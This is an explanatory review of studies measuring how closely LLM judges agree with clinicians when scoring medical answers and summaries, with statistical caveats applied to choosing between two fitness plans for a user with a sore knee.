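An LLM judge that always picks the same winner as experts could still pick unsafe advice. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed 26,804 pairwise judgements of 13 models by more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians' choices were a poor indicator of clinically meaningful failures in accuracy or harmlessness, and some highly ranked models still had substantial rates of these failures.

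The reasons clinicians give may help explain this. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians entered their own questions, chose between two models' answers, and cited depth and detail, or clarity of presentation, more often than factual accuracy. The dietitians and psychologists in 2024 paid more attention to errors, but having to explain every choice may have made them read more critically.

A physiotherapist comparing Marta's two plans therefore needs to apply the same pass-or-fail safety check as an LLM judge before deciding which plan fits her better.

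## Why do some clinical studies find that LLM judges agree with experts well?

When LLM judges compared discharge summaries at the German hospital, they agreed with clinicians much less than the clinicians agreed with one another. Other clinical studies report that LLM judges agree with experts about as much as experts agree with each other, or more. Most of those judges rated one answer at a time against detailed criteria, so the results may not apply to a choice between Marta's two plans.

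### Checking answers to surgical patients

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest agreement. The study used 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic and an AI assistant that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from an operation. The judge sorted each exchange into one of four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's remit and whether the assistant had handled it properly. Two physicians had independently sorted the same exchanges and settled their disagreements by discussion, with a third physician's help when needed.

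The judge chose the physicians' category in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. Always choosing the most common category would have matched the physicians only 68.8% of the time. Among exchanges that both the judge and the physicians placed within the remit, kappa for the quality of the answer was still about 0.85, so easy decisions about the remit don't explain the agreement.

The judge's prompt divided the decision into steps and supplied definitions, tie-breaking rules, examples and approved clinical guidance. The researchers had refined this prompt on 132 practice questions. Some failures were also easy to see, because an answer counted as a failure if the assistant had found no information to give.

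In the most common type of disagreement, which occurred in 50 exchanges, the physicians accepted an answer that the judge rejected. In half of these, the judge's reason was that the answer, though relevant, didn't address exactly what the patient had asked, such as when or how to do something. This objection is about as close as the study comes to assessing fit.

The assistant and the judge were the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they could have shared blind spots. The judge was slightly stricter than the physicians overall, which is evidence against simple favouritism but doesn't rule out shared errors. The published 95% interval, 91.7% to 94.5%, is probably too narrow, because its calculation assumes that the roughly eleven exchanges per patient are independent.

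### Scoring summaries and eye-care answers

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on summaries of patients' medical records. Seven physicians had scored the summaries on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organization. On 40 summaries set aside for testing, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians, where 1 means the scores match perfectly. Each evaluation took o3-mini 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, compared with ten minutes and about $50 for a physician.

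The 0.818 compares the median of the physicians' scores with the median of seven runs of the judge, which removes much of the random variation on both sides. This form of the statistic also estimates the reliability of two ratings averaged together. The equivalent for a single rating is 0.818 / (2 − 0.818), or 0.69, which is close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.677 that Croxford and colleagues also report. This is still good agreement, but weaker than most readers would assume from 0.818.

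LLM judges also agree well with experts when checking facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had a jury of LLMs check the facts in clinical summaries. According to Collaco and colleagues, the jury reached a kappa of about 0.81 with a panel of physicians and was statistically no worse than a single human evaluator.

In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026), four models answered 400 questions about eye conditions, taken from YouTube comments. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3 judged each answer, and Llama 3.3 70B broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist and a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) then rated 640 of the answers.

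| Kappa | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

On accuracy and empathy, the judge agreed with each doctor more closely than the doctors agreed with each other. The senior ophthalmologist had written the reference answers that the judge used, which probably brought the judge's accuracy ratings closer to the ophthalmologist's. Voting among models may have helped too, since it removes some random errors that remain in one person's ratings.

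The kappas for accuracy also depend on how the researchers chose the sample. They selected answers so that the judge had marked about half of the sample inaccurate, although it had marked fewer than 5% of all 6,400 answers that way. If the judge agreed with the ophthalmologist equally often on answers it marked accurate and those it marked inaccurate, the same 89.5% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.40 across the full set.

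### A less favourable result from Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda et al., July 2026) tested five LLM judges on about 3,000 answers that five language models and local clinicians had written to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Six other Rwandan clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as logical reasoning, possible harm and understanding of the local context. A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs.

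The last column shows the factor by which the odds of a higher score rose when an answer was one standard deviation longer. A value of 1 would mean that length made no difference.

| Rater | Criteria matched | Overall tendency | Effect of length on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 | Close to clinicians | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | Lenient | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Harsh | 1.20 |
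| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | Very lenient | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | Lenient | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | | | 1.20 |

Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about 12 cents per answer, while a clinician cost $9.17. The judges were also consistent across repeated runs, with a weighted kappa of 0.90 (a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses). But different judges agreed with one another (0.53) much more than they agreed with clinicians (0.22). The clinicians' agreement with one another was only 0.32, even though they had discussed their scores until the scores were within one point of each other.

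All five judges gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias. The clinicians saw possible bias in some answers, though they didn't always agree about it. The best combination of judges matched clinicians on five criteria, but not on this one. The same weakness could affect judgments of personalization. If a plan assumed, because Marta is a 46-year-old woman, that she wants to lose weight, a judge might mistake that stereotype for personalization.

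The number of matched criteria predicts pairwise verdicts poorly because it measures how strict a judge is. A judge that scored every plan one point too low would match clinicians on no criteria but could still pick the right winner every time. Kendall's tau-b is more useful because it depends only on the order of the scores. It averaged 0.24 between judges and clinicians and 0.37 between clinicians, so strictness doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

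Three of the judges rewarded longer answers far more than the clinicians did, despite an instruction to ignore length. This preference would also affect pairwise comparisons. The clinicians were also biased, giving higher scores to answers written by other people. Williams and colleagues point out that a judge may disagree with clinicians because the judge is closer to the truth.

### Clear criteria and visible facts

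*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, concludes that judges agree with clinicians more on objective qualities, such as factual accuracy, grammar and consistency, than on subjective or emotional ones. One of its examples is a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which five open-weight models rated 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models chose the experts' label 97.6% of the time for agreement with the scientific consensus, 70.0% for the extent of possible harm, 68.2% for missing content and 48.6% for empathy.

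The 97.6% is less impressive than it looks because very few answers contradicted the consensus, so a judge that approved everything would also have scored well. But when the researchers wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted the consensus, the judges caught almost all of them.

The judges agreed with experts least on empathy in that study, but empathy was among the qualities they agreed on most in the ophthalmology study. The ophthalmology study used newer judges, which may explain some of the difference. Its rubric also gave the top score only to answers that openly acknowledged or supported the patient's feelings, so a judge could look for a sentence that did this. However, a stock phrase such as "I understand this is worrying" could then earn the top score. Scoring a plan only on whether it mentions Marta's knee could produce high agreement in the same way.

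Clear definitions aren't always enough to produce strong agreement. Bulla and colleagues defined completeness as whether an answer addressed all, some or none of the patient's explicit medical questions, but agreement was only moderate. To apply that definition, a judge has to separate the questions in a rambling comment and decide whether a brief remark answers each one.

Comparing the Rwandan study with HealthBench also suggests that the choice of criteria affects agreement. Williams and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested in HealthBench. There, the judge marks whether an answer meets conditions written for each case, such as giving the right dose. The Rwandan study used the same eleven broad criteria for every answer. The questions and judges also differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the rubric.

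More guidance helps in some studies and not in others. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4o judge whose average error on a 0-to-3 scale fell from 1.20 to 0.62 as researchers added examples and scoring guidelines. In the German audit, the hospital's detailed rules made scoring worse. The results may differ because the researchers developed their guidelines for the judge, whereas the hospital had used its rules to train people.

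### One answer at a time

The studies that found good agreement also included many plainly wrong answers. The Mayo Clinic's assistant failed in 28% of exchanges, and finding those failures is a different task from choosing between two sound answers.

Suppose two assistants each answer correctly 72% of the time, independently of each other. The judge checks each answer separately and makes errors at the rates that Collaco and colleagues measured. If only one answer passes, that assistant wins the pair; otherwise, the pair is a tie.

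| The two answers | Share of pairs | Result of the separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| One correct, one wrong | 40% | Right winner in 85%, tie in 14%, wrong winner in under 1% |
| Both correct | 52% | Tie in 90%, accidental winner in 10% |
| Both wrong | 8% | Tie in 82%, accidental winner in 18% |

The judge rarely picks a wrong answer over a correct one. But in the 52% of pairs where both answers are correct, its checks don't show which is better. A developer comparing two good health coaches would mostly have pairs like these.

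Judging is difficult when two answers are close in quality and the criterion leaves the judge to weigh their strengths and faults. Seeing both answers at once isn't itself the problem, since the judges in Liu and colleagues' test did better that way.

### What a single figure can hide

A judge can also look accurate when researchers pool scores for different criteria into one statistic. Suppose a coach scores 40 plans for clarity and for fit. Half the plans get 5 for clarity and half get 4, while half get 2 for fit and half get 1. An LLM judge gives each score as often as the coach does but assigns the scores at random within each criterion. It can't tell a fitted plan from a generic one, and its correlation with the coach is about zero on each criterion. Across all 80 scores, however, the correlation is about 0.90, because both raters score clarity higher than fit.

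The result from Croxford and colleagues appears to pool criteria in this way. The published 95% interval is 0.77 to 0.85, which is what roughly 300 pairs of scores would produce. With only one score for each of the 40 summaries, the interval would be wider, from about 0.66 to 0.90. The o3-mini judge was much better than the random judge in the example, and its scores were close to the physicians' on most of the nine qualities. But 0.818 doesn't measure how well it ranked summaries on any single quality.

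Pooling also hid problems in the Rwanda study. Claude matched the clinicians on only four criteria. It was too lenient on some of the others and too strict on the rest, so averaged over all criteria it was only slightly stricter than the clinicians.

Agreement also depends on which expert verdict the judge is compared with. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. If three coaches split two to one over Marta's plans, any judge that picks a winner will agree with at least one of them.

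### When experts disagree

An LLM judge's modest agreement with experts can look excellent when the experts agree little with each other. MedHELM is a benchmark of medical tasks on which a jury of LLMs scored answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. In their smaller review, Li, Akhtar and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between the jury and clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. Neither figure is high, but the jury agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

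The jury's intraclass correlation of 0.47 was above 0.43 but could still have been higher. Individual clinicians' scores contain random variation, which averaging many scores removes. If both figures describe single ratings, a judge that always gave the average of a very large panel would have an intraclass correlation of about 0.60 with one clinician.

A developer's remedy depends on why the experts disagree. If coaches overlook details in Marta's record, averaging several coaches' verdicts gives a better standard. If one coach values quick progress and another values caution, averaging hides the choice between the two, and Marta may be the best person to make it.

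Across the studies reviewed by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, agreement was highest on structured documentation (0.82 to 0.93), lower on semi-structured assessments (0.64 to 0.79) and lowest on complex reasoning (0.47 to 0.71). The studies used different statistics, so the exact gaps mean little, but the trend fits the individual results. Choosing a 12-week plan for someone with a sore knee, short nights and her own preferences is closer to complex reasoning than to documentation.

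### Do stronger judges agree more?

Very weak judges do badly even with a good rubric. These are results from Croxford and colleagues for judges that received no examples:

| Judge | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 MoE | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| o3-mini | 0.80 | 0.67 |

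The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini did best. In one example, GPT-4o gave a summary 5 out of 5 for bringing the information together, while o3-mini and the physicians gave it 2 because the summary listed loosely related facts without prioritizing them.

Mixtral and GPT-4o have the same intraclass correlation, but Mixtral has a lower alpha because it typically scored summaries a point too high. A constant difference in strictness lowers alpha but not the intraclass correlation used here, so the intraclass correlation is more relevant to choosing between two plans.

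Above a certain level, the judge's strength seems to matter less than the task. The best results in this section came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini, and a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. None of these was among the strongest models of late 2026. In the Rwanda study, the much smaller MedGemma matched clinicians on more criteria than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although this partly reflects how strict each model was.

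Newer models have not always agreed well with experts. Li and colleagues describe a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators on medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. In another study, GPT-5.2 agreed with experts only 66% of the time when it classified how closely biomedical terms matched. In Feng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 also matched physicians' rankings poorly.

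These studies used different tasks, so they can't show whether agreement is rising or falling. If health advice follows the pattern of general benchmarks, a stronger judge should be better at noticing that a plan has Marta running too soon, but it may not agree with coaches much more often about which of two safe plans suits her better. Testing this would require old and new judges to compare the same pairs of plans, and several coaches to judge each pair.

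### Applying these results to Marta's plans

The favourable studies support asking a judge narrow questions about each plan. If a coach has specified that the user shouldn't run until climbing stairs no longer hurts, a judge can check whether the plan says so, much as the Mayo Clinic's judge checked answers against approved guidance. The developer would still need to test the judge on fitness plans, which are longer than most of those answers and may place the relevant instruction several weeks into the programme.

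The 93.1% figure is weak evidence of how often a judge and a coach would pick the same plan when asked which fits Marta better. To answer that question, the judge must decide which facts matter and how much, and both plans may be reasonable. The direct pairwise tests with dietitians, psychologists and hospital clinicians are better evidence, despite their limits.

A developer can use both kinds of evidence by having the judge check every plan against the coach's conditions and having coaches compare the pairs that the checks can't separate. If there are too many of these pairs for the coaches, the judge can compare the rest, but the developer should measure its agreement with coaches on pairs of this kind alone. Including pairs in which one plan ignores Marta's knee would raise the agreement rate without showing that the judge can choose between two plans that protect her knee.
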